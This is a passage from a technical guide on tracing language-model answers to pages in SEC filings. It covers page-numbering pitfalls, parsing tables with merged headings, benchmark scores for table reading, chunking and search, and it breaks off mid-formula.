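# Tracing language-model answers to pages in financial filings, and how far manual checking can be trusted

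## What it means to trace a figure to a page

Public companies in the United States must regularly submit reports, called filings, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The two main filings are the annual report, Form 10-K, and the quarterly report, Form 10-Q. Analysts now use language models to pull figures and claims out of filings. Tracing an answer means linking each figure in it to a specific place in a specific filing, so that a person can open the filing and check the figure.

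The SEC estimates in its proposed rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), that 5,976 companies must file 10-Qs. Each files three a year and covers the fourth quarter in its 10-K, for a total of roughly 18,000 quarterly and 6,000 annual reports. Investors use them to decide what to buy and sell, and analysts, investment advisers, underwriters and government agencies use them to produce research, ratings and datasets. A typical 10-K is 100 to 300 pages long, according to *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The risk factors alone averaged 14.3 pages across the 427 large companies covered in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The SEC's rule would let companies replace their 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report, but it was still a proposal on November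 24, 2026, when a group of Wharton professors criticized it in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026).

### How a system gets from a question to an answer

Most systems for this work use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a set of documents and a language model then answers from the results. Cheng and colleagues built one over the 10-Ks of all the S&P 500 companies, using fairly standard steps. The first three steps happen once, before anyone asks a question.

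1. Download each 10-K as a web page and convert it to PDF.
2. Extract the text and cut it into chunks, the pieces that the system stores and searches as units. Here a chunk is 2,500 characters long and shares half its text with the next one.
3. Index the chunks for keyword search, and also as vectors, lists of numbers that put passages with similar meanings close together.
4. When a question comes in, have a language model reword it more clearly and pick out keywords.
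5. Run both searches, take the top 20 chunks from the keyword search and the top 30 from the vector search, and merge the two rankings.
6. Rescore up to 30 of the merged chunks with a second model that reads the question and the chunk together. Usually 5 to 10 survive.
7. Give the surviving chunks and the question to a language model, with an instruction to answer from those chunks alone.

None of these steps puts a page number in the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, notes that standard retrieval-augmented generation does not include attribution, so developers have to add it. The place to add it is step 2, while the software is still reading the PDF page by page. The developer can store a source record with each chunk, giving the document name, filing date, section, page and type of content. If the record lacks the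 page, someone has to search the PDF for the passage. Even a careful record can be vague about the page, because a 2,500-character chunk may well start on one page and end on the next.

### How exactly an answer can name its source

A citation can point to a whole document or to a single table cell, and the less specific it is, the more work a person has to do to check it.

| What the citation names | Example | What the checker still has to do |
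|---|---|---|
| Document | A company's latest 10-K | Search the whole filing, and decide which of several mentions the answer rests on |
| Section | Item 1A, Risk Factors | Read some 14 pages in a typical large company's filing |
| Page | Page 48 | Work out which page 48, then find the figure among the tables and text on it |
| Block of a page | A rectangle drawn around one table | Find the row and column, and look outside the rectangle for units and footnotes |
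| Table cell | Row "Operating profit", latest year | Confirm that the headings really belong to that cell and that they match the claim |

Research has mostly traced answers to large units of text. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of the studies they surveyed cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs, against 12% for sentences and 2% for individual tokens (words or parts of words). Text is the evidence in 96% of the studies. Only a few cite tables, table cells or regions of an image, which is a drawback for finance, where the evidence for a number is often a table. The survey does not include the page as a level of citation, but pages are useful to human readers because an analyst can turn to one and a colleague can find it again.

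A cell reference removes the need to search for a figure, but the check then depends on whether software matched the number to the right headings. Merged cells, in which one heading spans several columns, make that matching error-prone.

### Which page 48?

Even in an ordinary PDF, "page 48" can mean three things. Wyatt (2024) distinguishes them in *PDF-UX*, an article for the PDF Association, the format's industry body. The page index is counted by software from 0, the page number is counted from 1, and the page label, such as "iv" or "48", should match what appears in the page's header or footer. In Wyatt's example, a document opens with four pages of front matter, i to iv, so the page with "1" printed on it is PDF page 5 and has index 4.

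In a 10-K with the same four opening pages, a revenue table on the page with "48" printed at the foot is on PDF page 52, which has index 51. The extraction software stores the index, so the answer cites "page 51". An analyst who goes by the printed numbers lands three pages past the table, and one who types 51 into a viewer that ignores page labels lands one page before it. If the developer added one to the index, the answer cites "page 52", which is correct in that viewer but four pages off for anyone who goes by the printed numbers. None of these citations looks wrong, because the cited page exists and, in that part of a 10-K, quite likely has other financial figures on it.

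Page labels would fix this, but files often lack them. Wyatt tried five popular tools that turn Word documents into PDFs, plus LibreOffice and Apple Pages, and none of them exported any label data. Viewers also handle labels differently. In an informal survey in July 2024, the PDF Association typed "iv" into popular desktop viewers to see whether they would go to the fourth page. It listed nine that did, including Adobe Acrobat, Apple Preview and Firefox. Two people with the same file and the same citation can therefore end up on different pages. A link is safer than a bare page number because PDF links always number pages from 1 at the start of the file.

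Official documents on EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, usually have no fixed pages. The SEC's *Create an HTML Document* (2024) lists the accepted formats for them as HTML, plain text and, when specific criteria are met, PDF. Most PDFs on EDGAR are unofficial copies, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025). HTML text shifts to fit the window or the paper. The SEC does not require page breaks, according to *Why can't I control the pagination of my HTML document*, a help page from the filing-software maker Novaworks. Filers customarily copy the breaks from their original document, but text still spills over when someone prints the result. Readers also can't jump to page 48, because browsers have no standard way to navigate by page, as W3C's accessibility guidance notes in *Fixed Reference Points*.

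When Cheng and colleagues convert HTML filings to PDF, the page numbers are those of their own copy. Another firm using different margins will get different ones. This is a worse problem than the front-matter offset, which is constant, so a developer can correct it by subtracting four. The converted copy gains a page each time a page spills over, so a citation near the front may be right while one in the notes to the financial statements is several pages out.

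"The annual report" is also too vague a name for the document. AMC Theatres' *Annual Reports* page lists three documents filed in 2025: a 167-page 10-K in February, a 48-page amended 10-K/A in April, and a 152-page annual report to shareholders in October. All three have a page 48, so "page 48 of the annual report" could refer to any of them. There is usually also an earnings release, which often gives the same results first. The SEC found one alongside almost three quarters of quarterly and annual reports.

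EDGAR gives every submission a stable, unique accession number, made up of ten digits for the account that logged in to file it, two for the year, and a running count. The account may belong to a filing agent, so the first ten digits don't reliably identify the company. A submission can also hold several documents, so the source record needs the file name as well. For an HTML filing, the record should probably contain the accession number, the file name, the nearest heading and a few words of exact text that the reader can search for. A page number is then a convenience, and it should come with a note of which page numbering it uses.

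### Four questions about one citation

When people say that a citation "checks out", they may mean that the cited page exists, that it contains the figure, that it supports the claim, or that the claim answers the analyst's question.

*Arabic Financial NLP* (El-Haj, 2026), a book chapter on processing financial documents, includes an invented disclosure that shows how much these differ. A company's revenue rises from 100 million to 112 million riyals while its operating profit falls from 10 million to 9 million. We could place that passage on page 3 of a 20-page report and ask a system for operating profit in the later period.

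| Answer and citation | Page exists? | Contains the figure? | Supports the claim? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit was 9 million, page 30 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Operating profit was 9 million, page 7 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The company lost 9 million, page 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operating profit was 10 million in the earlier period, page 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
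| Operating profit was 9 million in the later period, page 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can check whether a page exists by looking at the page count. Checking whether the page contains the figure is nearly as easy, but a plain text search will fail when the units differ. For example, the answer may give 112,000,000 where the page has "112" under the heading "millions of riyals". A text search also fails on calculated figures. The 10% fall in operating profit follows from the passage but does not appear in it, so a search for "10%" fails even though the page fully supports the claim. El-Haj recommends recording whether a value comes straight from the text or from a calculation, and keeping the calculation.

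Someone has to read the cited page to check whether it supports the answer. El-Haj warns that an answer may cite a real page that does not support the claim, or that supports one clause of a sentence but not the other. Researchers measure support with citation recall, which is whether the cited sources together support the whole answer, and citation precision, which is the share of those sources that the answer needs. The wording matters as much as the number. In the same invented disclosure, management blames higher operating costs for the fall in profit and expects an improvement if demand stabilizes. An answer that presents the costs as an established cause, or the improvement as certain, goes beyond its source even if every digit is right.

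The row with the earlier period's profit is the most worrying because the cited page does support the stated figure, but the figure answers a different question. According to El-Haj, a usable value must carry its metric, unit, period and entity, along with its location in the source. A mistake in any one of these can produce an answer like this. Mistaking the entity is a danger in a large collection, because 10-Ks follow a common structure and a search can return the corresponding paragraph from another company's filing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that confusion between similar filings remains a weakness of their system.

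After a restatement, two different figures for the same year can both be correctly traced to a page. For example, a company might report its 2024 revenue, find an error, and print the corrected figure beside its 2025 revenue a year later. The right figure to cite depends on the analyst's purpose. An analyst studying what investors knew in early 2025 needs the original, while one computing growth needs the corrected figure.

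### Inline XBRL

For some figures, much of this context is already in the filing in a form that software can read. Inline XBRL is a system of machine-readable tags that companies embed in their reports. The tag on a "112" in a revenue row records that the figure is revenue, along with its currency, scale and period. Concepts such as revenue come from a shared list, which the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2024) calls a taxonomy. Companies used to prepare a readable document and a separate tagged copy of the data. Rules that the SEC adopted in 2018 and phased in over time combined the two, and the SEC's *Inline XBRL* describes how a reader on EDGAR can click a figure to see its definition and reporting period. Because the tag is attached to the number and not to a page, it stays with the number when the text reflows, and a program can compare an answer with it. In 10-Ks and 10-Qs,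 the tagging requirement mainly applies to the cover page and the financial statements with their notes and schedules, so a number that appears only in management's discussion of the results will often have no tag.

### When the filing itself is wrong

A claim that passes all four questions is consistent with the filing but may still be false. El-Haj distinguishes faithfulness to a source from truth, since a summary can accurately report a company's claim without establishing that the claim is correct. Filings sometimes contain errors. In the 2024 season, fifteen Fortune 500 companies ticked the box on the 10-K cover for corrections to earlier financial statements, up from thirteen the year before, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Trends From the 2024 Reporting Season* (2025). Quarterly figures also get less outside scrutiny than annual ones, because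 an independent accountant must review the statements in a 10-Q but need not audit them. Under US auditing standards, such a review gives no basis for an opinion on whether the statements are fairly presented.

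## Reading tables with merged and layered headings

A "12" in a filing might be a profit of 12 million dollars, a loss of the same size, or a pointer to note 12. Readers can distinguish these only by the headings. A number's header path is the full set of row and column headings that apply to it, together with its unit and period. *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,026 test questions about financial documents, stores every number in a table with its row label, column label, unit and period, because the same number can mean different things for a quarter, a full year, one business segment or the whole company.

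### A small example

Companies often break their results down by segment, meaning a line of business. The invented company below has three segments, and it sold one of them, Marine, in 2024.

```
Segment results
(in millions)
                                Nine months ended
                                  September 30,
                                2025        2024
Equipment
   Revenue                    $  412      $  385
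   Operating profit (loss)        31         (12)
Services
   Revenue                       268¹        241
   Operating profit (loss)        54          49
Marine
   Revenue                                    18
Total revenue                 $  680      $  644

¹ Includes $9 million from an acquired business.
```

A person sees most of the table's structure at a glance, but software has to recover each part of it separately. The heading "Nine months ended September 30," covers both years. The indents show which "Revenue" belongs to which segment. The brackets mean a loss, the raised 1 is a footnote mark, and the blank cell in the Marine row is in the 2025 column.

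### Assembling one header path

HTML, the usual format for filings on EDGAR, represents a merged cell as a single cell with a column span or a row span. Here the "Nine months ended" heading has a column span of 2, and the blank corner above the row labels has a row span of 2. A program could find the header path of "(12)" like this:

1. Draw up an empty grid of 3 columns and 11 rows.
2. Fill the top row from the left. The blank corner takes the first column of the top two rows. The "Nine months ended" heading covers columns 2 and 3, so the program copies its text into both.
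3. Fill the next row, using only free positions. The corner already occupies column 1, so "2025" goes into column 2 and "2024" into column 3.
4. Decide where the headings stop. This is harder than it looks, because years are numbers too. A program that treats the first row with digits in it as data will lose the years.
5. Group the rows. "Equipment" has no numbers and the rows under it start further to the right, so it is their group heading. The group ends at "Services", which is back at the left margin.
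6. Go up from "(12)" and collect "2024" and "Nine months ended September 30,". Then go left and collect "Operating profit (loss)" and its group heading, "Equipment".
7. Add "in millions" from above the table and the dollar sign from the first row of figures, and turn the brackets into a minus sign.

The result is "Equipment, operating profit (loss), nine months ended September 30, 2024: −12 million dollars", although the cell contained only "(12)".

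*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents tables in much the same way, reducing each cell to a triple of row path, column path and value. It is a benchmark for document parsers, software that turns pages into structured text. Two tables match if their triples match, whatever markup the parser used, so a number under the wrong year is an error even if every digit is right. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own parser ranks first in the benchmark.

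### The same table as plain text and as Markdown

Many systems pass tables to the language model as plain text. A simple extraction of the example might give this:

```
Segment results (in millions)
Nine months ended September 30,
2025 2024
Equipment
Revenue $ 412 $ 385
Operating profit (loss) 31 (12)
Services
Revenue 2681 241
Operating profit (loss) 54 49
Marine
Revenue 18
Total revenue $ 680 $ 644
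```

A capable model could probably work out most of this, because the table is short and the years are in the same order as the figures. But nothing now shows which year the 18 belongs to, and a model that reads from the left will put it in 2025. Adding the figures identifies the correct year, since 385, 241 and 18 add up to 644. The footnote mark has turned Services revenue of 268 into 2,681. Without the indents, "Total revenue" looks like another line of the Marine segment.

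Markdown, a light markup language, is another common output format. It keeps the columns but has no merged cells:

```
|                         | Nine months ended September 30, |      |
|-------------------------|---------------------------------|------|
|                         | 2025                            | 2024 |
| Equipment               |                                 |      |
| Revenue                 | $412                            | $385 |
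| Operating profit (loss) | 31                              | (12) |
```

Doulcet and colleagues point out that when a heading spans several columns, a Markdown table puts its text in the first column and leaves the others empty, and that only the top row counts as a header. Formally, the 2024 column therefore has no heading, and the labels "2025" and "2024" are data.

One way round this is to output tables as HTML, which keeps the spans. Another is to write the whole path into each heading:

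```
|                                    | Nine months ended Sept. 30, 2025 | Nine months ended Sept. 30, 2024 |
|------------------------------------|----------------------------------|----------------------------------|
| Equipment: Revenue                 | $412                             | $385                             |
| Equipment: Operating profit (loss) | $31                              | −$12                             |
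```

ParseBench-2 classes joining two header rows as a major error, as serious as leaving values out. That makes some sense if a parser's job is to reproduce the page, but the joined version is better for tracing a figure because it puts all of a number's column headings in one place. Developers who choose a parser by its benchmark score should check that the benchmark rewards the output they need.

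### Currency signs, indents, footnotes and page breaks

Filers often put the dollar sign, the digits and the closing bracket in separate HTML cells so that the digits line up. The two year columns of the example then become six, and each year heading spans three of them. Typically only the first row and the total have dollar signs. If a program simply drops empty cells, the Equipment rows come out like this:

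| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $ | 412 | $ | 385 |
| Operating profit (loss) | 31 | (12 | ) | |

The third cell now holds a 2025 figure in one row and a 2024 figure in the next. To avoid this, the program should join each lone dollar sign to the number on its right and each lone closing bracket to the number on its left, and only then remove columns that are empty in every row. The brackets need particular care because without them the 12 million loss becomes a 12 million profit. Doulcet and colleagues count a lost minus sign or bracket as a critical error, their term for one that can mislead a reader.

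Indents are easy to lose when text is extracted, because in HTML they are usually styling and in a PDF they are only a slight horizontal shift. Long labels make the problem worse. If "Research and development" wraps onto a second line, a parser may produce one row labelled "Research and" and another labelled "development". Step 5 above would then wrongly treat "Research and" as a group heading because that row has no numbers.

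If a program reads a footnote mark as part of a number, the number becomes about ten times as large, as with 2,681 above. A program can also remove the mark correctly but lose the note. An analyst comparing Services revenue across the two years would want to know that $9 million of the increase came from an acquisition, so the note belongs in the record of that cell.

When a table runs over a page break, some filers repeat the headings and some do not. The parser may treat a repeated heading as a row of data in the middle of the table, which does little harm. Starting a new table at the break is worse, because the part on the second page may then have no column headings. To fix this, the parser can carry the headings forward when a page opens with an unheaded table that has the same columns as the last one. The citation should then name both the page with the headings and the page with the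 number, because a reviewer who opens only the second cannot tell what year the number belongs to.

Benchmarks were slow to cover this case. TEDS and GriTS, the usual scores for table reading, compare one predicted table with one correct table. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a dataset of full-page and multi-page tables, extends both scores to whole documents by pairing predicted tables with correct ones in the way that gives the highest total score.

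### TEDS and GriTS

TEDS, short for tree edit distance-based similarity, treats a table as a tree in which the table branches into rows and the rows into cells. It counts the smallest set of changes that would turn the parser's tree into the correct one. *ConRTF* (2026), a paper on recognizing table structure, gives the formula:

TEDS = 1 − d / max(|T_parser|, |T_correct|)

Here d is the edit distance between the two trees, and |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. Adding or removing a cell increases d by 1, and changing a cell's text increases it by a fraction that depends on how many characters differ. A variant, TEDS-S, compares only the structure of the tables.

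GriTS, or grid table similarity, treats both tables as grids, finds the best alignment of their rows and columns, and adds up how similar the aligned cells are. It has separate versions for the cells' text, spans and position on the page. A perfect score is 1 on both TEDS and GriTS.

Neither score checks a number together with its headings, so both can be high for a table that is badly wrong. The correct tree for the segment table has 45 nodes: the table, its head and body, 11 rows and 31 cells. If a parser swaps the headings "2025" and "2024" and gets everything else right, each heading has one wrong character in four. Each adds 0.25 to d, for a total of 0.5. TEDS is then 1 − 0.5/45, or 0.989, even though every figure in the table is under the wrong year.

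The table below illustrates two more mistakes. In one, the parser doesn't account for the corner cell being two rows deep, so the year headings shift one column to the left. This puts the 2025 figures under "2024" and leaves the 2024 figures with no year. In the other, the parser skips the blank in the Marine row and puts the 18 under 2025.

| Mistake | Figures with a wrong or missing year | TEDS | GriTS (text) |
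|---|---|---|---|
| Year headings swapped | 11 of 11 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Year headings one column too far left | 11 of 11 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| Blank skipped in the Marine row | 1 of 11 | 0.956 | 0.939 |

The swap, which spoils the whole table, scores higher than the slip that misplaces one number. In a longer table, these mistakes would lower the score even less, since the same few cells would be a smaller share of the total. Doulcet and colleagues give the example of a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers that scored 98.7 out of 100 on LlamaIndex's earlier metric, which averages GriTS with a comparison of rows.

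These scores can also fall when the parser has read the table correctly. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) notes that GriTS compares cells as strings of characters, so it does not recognize two ways of writing the same value as equal. If a parser writes "(12)" as "−12", the similarity for that cell is about 0.57, which is lower than the 0.75 for a heading with the wrong year.

ParseBench-2 is designed to fix both problems. It compares the triples described earlier and caps a page's score when it finds a serious error. A single wrong digit, or a single number under the wrong heading, limits the page to 90 out of 100. On LlamaIndex's tests of whether a metric treats errors according to their seriousness, the new table metric scored 87.8 out of 100 and the best outside metric scored 58.2. The researchers tuned their metric on those kinds of tests, so the comparison is biased in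 its favor. But scoring a number together with its headings seems clearly right for financial work.

### Damage measured on one long report

Software also makes mistakes of this kind when it converts a PDF, before any language model processes the text. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, measured the damage in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. They converted the PDF to Markdown with pymupdf4llm and looked for broken numbers and words.

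| Type of damage | Instances |
|---|---|
| Whole number that had probably lost its decimal point | 174 |
| Comma or point alone in a cell | 139 |
| Word split across cells | 133 |
| Detached comma or point whose number they could identify | 22 |
| Decimal point separated from its digits | 15 |

The damage affected 381 rows containing numbers, or 3.0% of all such rows. In 11 rows, or 0.09%, a number had the wrong magnitude. The clearest case is a statement of loans with printed interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent. The converter put the digits in one cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so the rates became 1100 and 1000. Elsewhere it turned a deficit of 26,837.65 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) into 2683765, with the comma and decimal point on the next line.

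The report prints two dots for "nil" in 17,734 cells. The researchers first counted these as stray decimal points, which overstated the damage about fortyfold.

An error rate of 0.09% is nearly negligible for someone asking random questions about the report. But almost all of the 15 separated decimal points are in two statements. An analyst working on those loans would keep running into them, so an average over the whole document is not much use to that analyst.

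No search method can repair this, because search can only choose among the lines that the converter produced. A good search will find the line with the interest rate, but that line contains 1100. The damage to the deficit figure is worse, since "26,837.65" does not appear anywhere in the converted text. Tamang and colleagues first judged that one system had failed on the loan question, then discovered that it had found the right lines and read them correctly. They put such questions in a separate category so that these errors would not be counted against the search method. A language model may sometimes guess the correct value, for example because an interest rate of 1100 per cent is absurd, but it has no such clue when the misplaced decimal point leaves a believable number.

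The only way to correct this error is to go back to the original page, so a citation should link to the PDF. If it links to the converted text instead, a reviewer will find 1100 there and approve the answer, even though the PDF shows 11.00.

Arithmetic can also expose bad rows. When the researchers wrote their test questions, they worried less about misread digits than about correct digits taken from the wrong column, because someone who rereads the table the same way will not notice the mistake. So they checked the columns against sums that had to hold, such as opening balance plus additions minus repayments equals closing balance. This works well for finding a single value placed in the wrong column. It would miss the swapped years in the segment table, where each column still adds up under the wrong heading.

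### Choosing a converter

Before settling on pymupdf4llm, Tamang and colleagues tried four converters on the full report.

| Converter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| pymupdf4llm | Kept row labels beside their figures, but garbled the table of contents and added an empty first column to many rows |
| CloudConvert | Squeezed up to 30 printed rows into one cell |
| MarkItDown | Separated row labels from their figures and broke the tables into pieces of about two rows each |
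| Docling | Ran out of memory and never finished |

The three converters that finished all recovered about the same set of distinct numbers, roughly 15,940. CloudConvert's output had some 39,000 more digits than pymupdf4llm's, but only because it contained repeated content. CloudConvert would have come out best by digit count or by number of garbled characters, but the researchers considered its output the least usable of the three. Checking only whether all the numbers came through will therefore miss the most important failure, numbers without their labels. A better test is to compare the full header paths of about twenty cells from the hardest tables with the PDF.

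All these counts come from one document, and the damage counts from one converter. The researchers rated the converters themselves, knowing which one they already used, and Docling's failure was partly due to the memory settings on their Windows machine. They expect a commercial parser to do less damage. The figures show that conversion damage exists and is worth measuring, but not how much to expect in a 10-K.

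### How well current systems read tables

Research on financial tables has moved from recognizing their structure to answering questions that depend on it. FinTabNet, from 2021, contains tables from the annual reports of large US companies, with each table's structure marked up. HiTab and MultiHiertt, both from 2022, contain questions about tables with layered headings. HiTab's tables come largely from statistical reports, and MultiHiertt's come from financial reports with several such tables each. Both datasets provide the tables in clean digital form, so they test a model's reasoning more than its ability to read a page.

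Parsers now do well on general benchmarks. *AgenticOCR* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual accuracy at 90–95% on OmniDocBench, a widely used collection of mixed documents, and calls full-document reading largely solved. *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026), a parser for financial reports, reached a TEDS of 91.34 out of 100 on the same benchmark. Its score for structure alone was 93.85, so some of its errors were in cell layout rather than text.

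*FinixDoc* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reports that models with strong OmniDocBench scores still often failed on the company's own documents. On the paper's financial benchmark, its parser scored 81.43, about five points ahead of the next-best open model. However, the company's documents include phone photographs of receipts and insurance claims, which are much harder to read than a filing that has always been digital. The paper's criticism that benchmarks neglect very large pages and dense tables with many columns is more relevant to filings.

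Merged cells are still one of the features that separate good systems from weaker ones. When LlamaIndex released the first *ParseBench* (2026) in April, the leading systems performed similarly on most tables and differed mainly on deeply nested headers, merged cells and tables that cross pages. In November, *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) still listed merged cells and spanning headers among the traditional difficulties that LlamaIndex's new model was meant to handle.

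ParseBench-2, also from November, has the most recent comparison of parsers with general vision models (language models that accept images). These are some of the ten systems with the highest overall scores. "Locating" is how accurately a system marks where on the page its content came from, which matters for citations.

| System | Type | Tables | Locating | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | Parser | 94.6 | 87.5 | $0.028 |
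| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vision model | 94.1 | 86.2 | $0.065 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | Vision model | 92.8 | 88.1 | $0.027 |
| Datalab (Accurate) | Parser | 90.3 | 70.1 | $0.010 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | Parser | 87.2 | 88.6 | $0.004 |
| Reducto | Parser | 84.9 | 84.1 | $0.030 |

The best parser beats the best vision model by only half a point on tables, a gap too small to mean much when the benchmark's makers also sell that parser. The leading vision models had a higher median table score than the parsers tested. Price is a poor guide to quality, since Reducto costs three times as much as Datalab and locates tables much better but reads them less well.

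One serious error caps a page's score at 90, so an average of 94.6 could mean that about half the pages contain a wrong or misplaced number. It could also mean that 19 pages out of 20 are perfect and the last fails completely. The score is therefore not the percentage of numbers that are right. The table score also combines 319 pages of financial tables and 149 pages of complex headers with insurance rate tables and general business documents, so a firm that wants an error rate for 10-Ks will have to measure it on those filings.

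### HTML, a parser or a picture of the page?

For a US filing on EDGAR, the HTML is usually the best starting point because the digits are already text, which avoids misreading them, and the column and row spans are explicit. Where a figure also has an inline XBRL tag, a program can compare the tag with the header path and flag any disagreement. The main difficulty is handling separate cells for dollar signs, empty spacer columns, and indents that exist only as styling.

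Converting the HTML to PDF first, as Cheng, Lai and colleagues did for their S&P 500 system, provides page numbers but loses much of this table structure. An ordinary PDF mostly records where characters go on the page, so the next program has to infer the merged cells that were marked explicitly in the HTML. It makes more sense to read the figures from the HTML and use the PDF only to look up the page.

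A parser is the natural choice when there is no HTML, as with many foreign annual reports, glossy reports to shareholders and scanned documents. It also returns page numbers and often a rectangle around each table, which help a reviewer find the evidence. At the prices above, parsing a 200-page report costs about $0.80 to $6. The main risk is that the output looks tidy even when the headings are wrong.

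Giving a vision model the page image avoids the converter and preserves the indents, the rules under spanning headings and the decimal point in 11.00. At $0.065 a page, the same 200-page report would cost $13, which is affordable for one filing but adds up over thousands. Fine detail can still be lost. *AgenticOCR* describes how systems compress a full page to fit the model's limit on image input, which puts small print and rotated tables most at risk. It instead lets a model zoom in on the relevant region, rotate it if necessary and read only that region. The tool reports the region's position on the original page, so the evidence remains easy to trace.

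*FinixDoc* reports that current vision models also tend to fill in something plausible when a page is too poor to read. This is worse than a blank, which an analyst would notice. The risk is much lower for clean digital pages than for old scans. For most filings, then, the page image is probably most useful as a second reading of tables whose totals do not add up or whose headings are still unclear from the HTML or the parser's output.

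## Splitting and searching filings so the right page comes back

Once software has read a filing, the developer has to split the text into chunks, label them and choose a search method. A poor choice at any of these steps can give the model the wrong page, or the right text without a page number to cite.

### What the source record has to hold

Page numbers are easy to lose when software joins all the pages into one text before splitting it. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts each PDF into a single Markdown file, then splits the file into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens, at a heading or paragraph break where possible. The paper describes storing fields such as the file name, year, quarter and a summary of the document with each chunk, but no page number.

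This is easy to fix during extraction. The program records the character position at which each page begins, then uses a chunk's start and end positions to look up its pages. If page 14 begins at character 30,000 and page 15 at character 32,200, a chunk covering characters 31,000 to 33,000 spans both pages. When the model takes a figure from that chunk, the program can use the figure's own position to cite the exact page.

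If the invented segment table shown earlier ran over a page break, the source record for its second half might look like this:

```
Document   10-Q, accession number 0000000000-25-000123, q3report.htm
Filed      November 5, 2025
Period     Nine months ended September 30, 2025
Section    Notes to the financial statements, segment results
Page       PDF page 15, printed page 13
Content    Table, continued from PDF page 14
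Headings   "Nine months ended September 30," "2025" "2024" "in millions"
           (from PDF page 14)
Text       Services / Revenue 268 241 / Operating profit (loss) 54 49 ...
```

The headings have their own page number so that the citation can name both pages. They also need a separate field, because if the program pastes them into the text, nobody can later tell which words are on page 15.

Section labels need testing too. Tamang and colleagues wrote analysis code that used Markdown headings to identify the current section. But their converter had turned the running title of each statement into a table row, so the code assigned about a hundred lines to the previous statement. As a result, the researchers at first recorded one correct answer as citing the wrong statement. They found the mistake, which no accuracy score would have exposed, by reading the raw lines.

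### Where to cut

The simplest method is to split a filing into chunks of a fixed number of characters, but this often separates a figure from its headings. In the 780-page Gujarat report that Tamang and colleagues used, tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (100 lakh), and a line such as "(Rs. in lakh)" gives the unit. They found that this line is a median of 13 lines above the figure, at least 26 lines above for one figure in ten, and 143 lines above at most. If a chunk starts between the unit line and the figure, the model receives a normal-looking number without its unit and could misread it by a factor of 100.

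The researchers also built a table-aware chunker. At every cut, it searches up to 200 preceding lines for the nearest unit and the nearest year heading, and copies both to the top of the new chunk. It limits the length of the copied lines so they can't crowd out the figures. An earlier version copied the first rows of the table instead, which didn't help because the unit is usually printed above the table.

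The table gives the percentage of chunks with figures that contained no unit or no year.

| Chunk size (characters) | No unit: fixed size | No unit: table-aware | No year: fixed size | No year: table-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 14.7% | 73.8% | 30.1% |
| 1,500 | 36.3% | 1.0% | 55.8% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| 2,500 | 11.6% | 0.2% | 43.5% | 28.3% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 0.4% | 40.5% | 27.2% |

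Small chunks did the most damage on this report, although developers often choose them to make search more precise. Carrying the unit along with each chunk almost eliminates missing units at chunk sizes of 1,500 characters and above. The year, however, is still missing about 28% of the time at every chunk size. The researchers explain that the year appears only once in some tables that span many pages, and they conclude that no way of cutting the text in advance can fix this.

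That conclusion seems too strong. The chunker looks back 200 lines whatever the chunk size, so chunk size unsurprisingly makes little difference. The report averages about 25 lines per page, so 200 lines is only about eight pages. A program that kept the year from the start of each table, or stored the period in the source record, would probably recover many of the missing years.

When each chunk is a whole page, the chunk identifies the page to cite. There is also good evidence that a page usually gives a model enough context. In *AgenticRAG*, a Microsoft paper by Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), GPT-5-mini correctly answered 94.0% of 150 questions about company filings when given the full pages containing the evidence. Whole-page chunks work less well for tables that continue from an earlier page, and for pages with several tables, which are hard to represent with a single vector. Some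 systems search images of the pages instead of text.

A system can also search small chunks but give the model more of the surrounding text. Lumer, Melich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval*, a paper from the accounting firm PwC, added the chunks on both sides of each match. A language model acting as judge chose the resulting answers 65% of the time on a set of 50 questions, and the extra step took 0.2 seconds. Answers got worse when Dadopoulos and colleagues instead added chunks from anywhere that shared topics or company names with the best matches.

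For most filings, this suggests searching small table-aware chunks and then passing the model the whole page, plus any headings from an earlier page.

Finally, the developer can skip splitting and put the whole filing in the prompt. The filings that Suresh and colleagues used average about 116,000 tokens, which current models can take in. The developer still has to mark the page breaks so that the model can cite pages. The main drawbacks are the cost of processing the whole filing again for every question and having to know in advance which filing to use.

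### Keyword search against vector search

Dense retrieval turns the question and each chunk into vectors and returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest to the question's. It can match "sales" in a question with "revenue" in a filing. BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search, and it scores a chunk like this:

score = sum over question words t of IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

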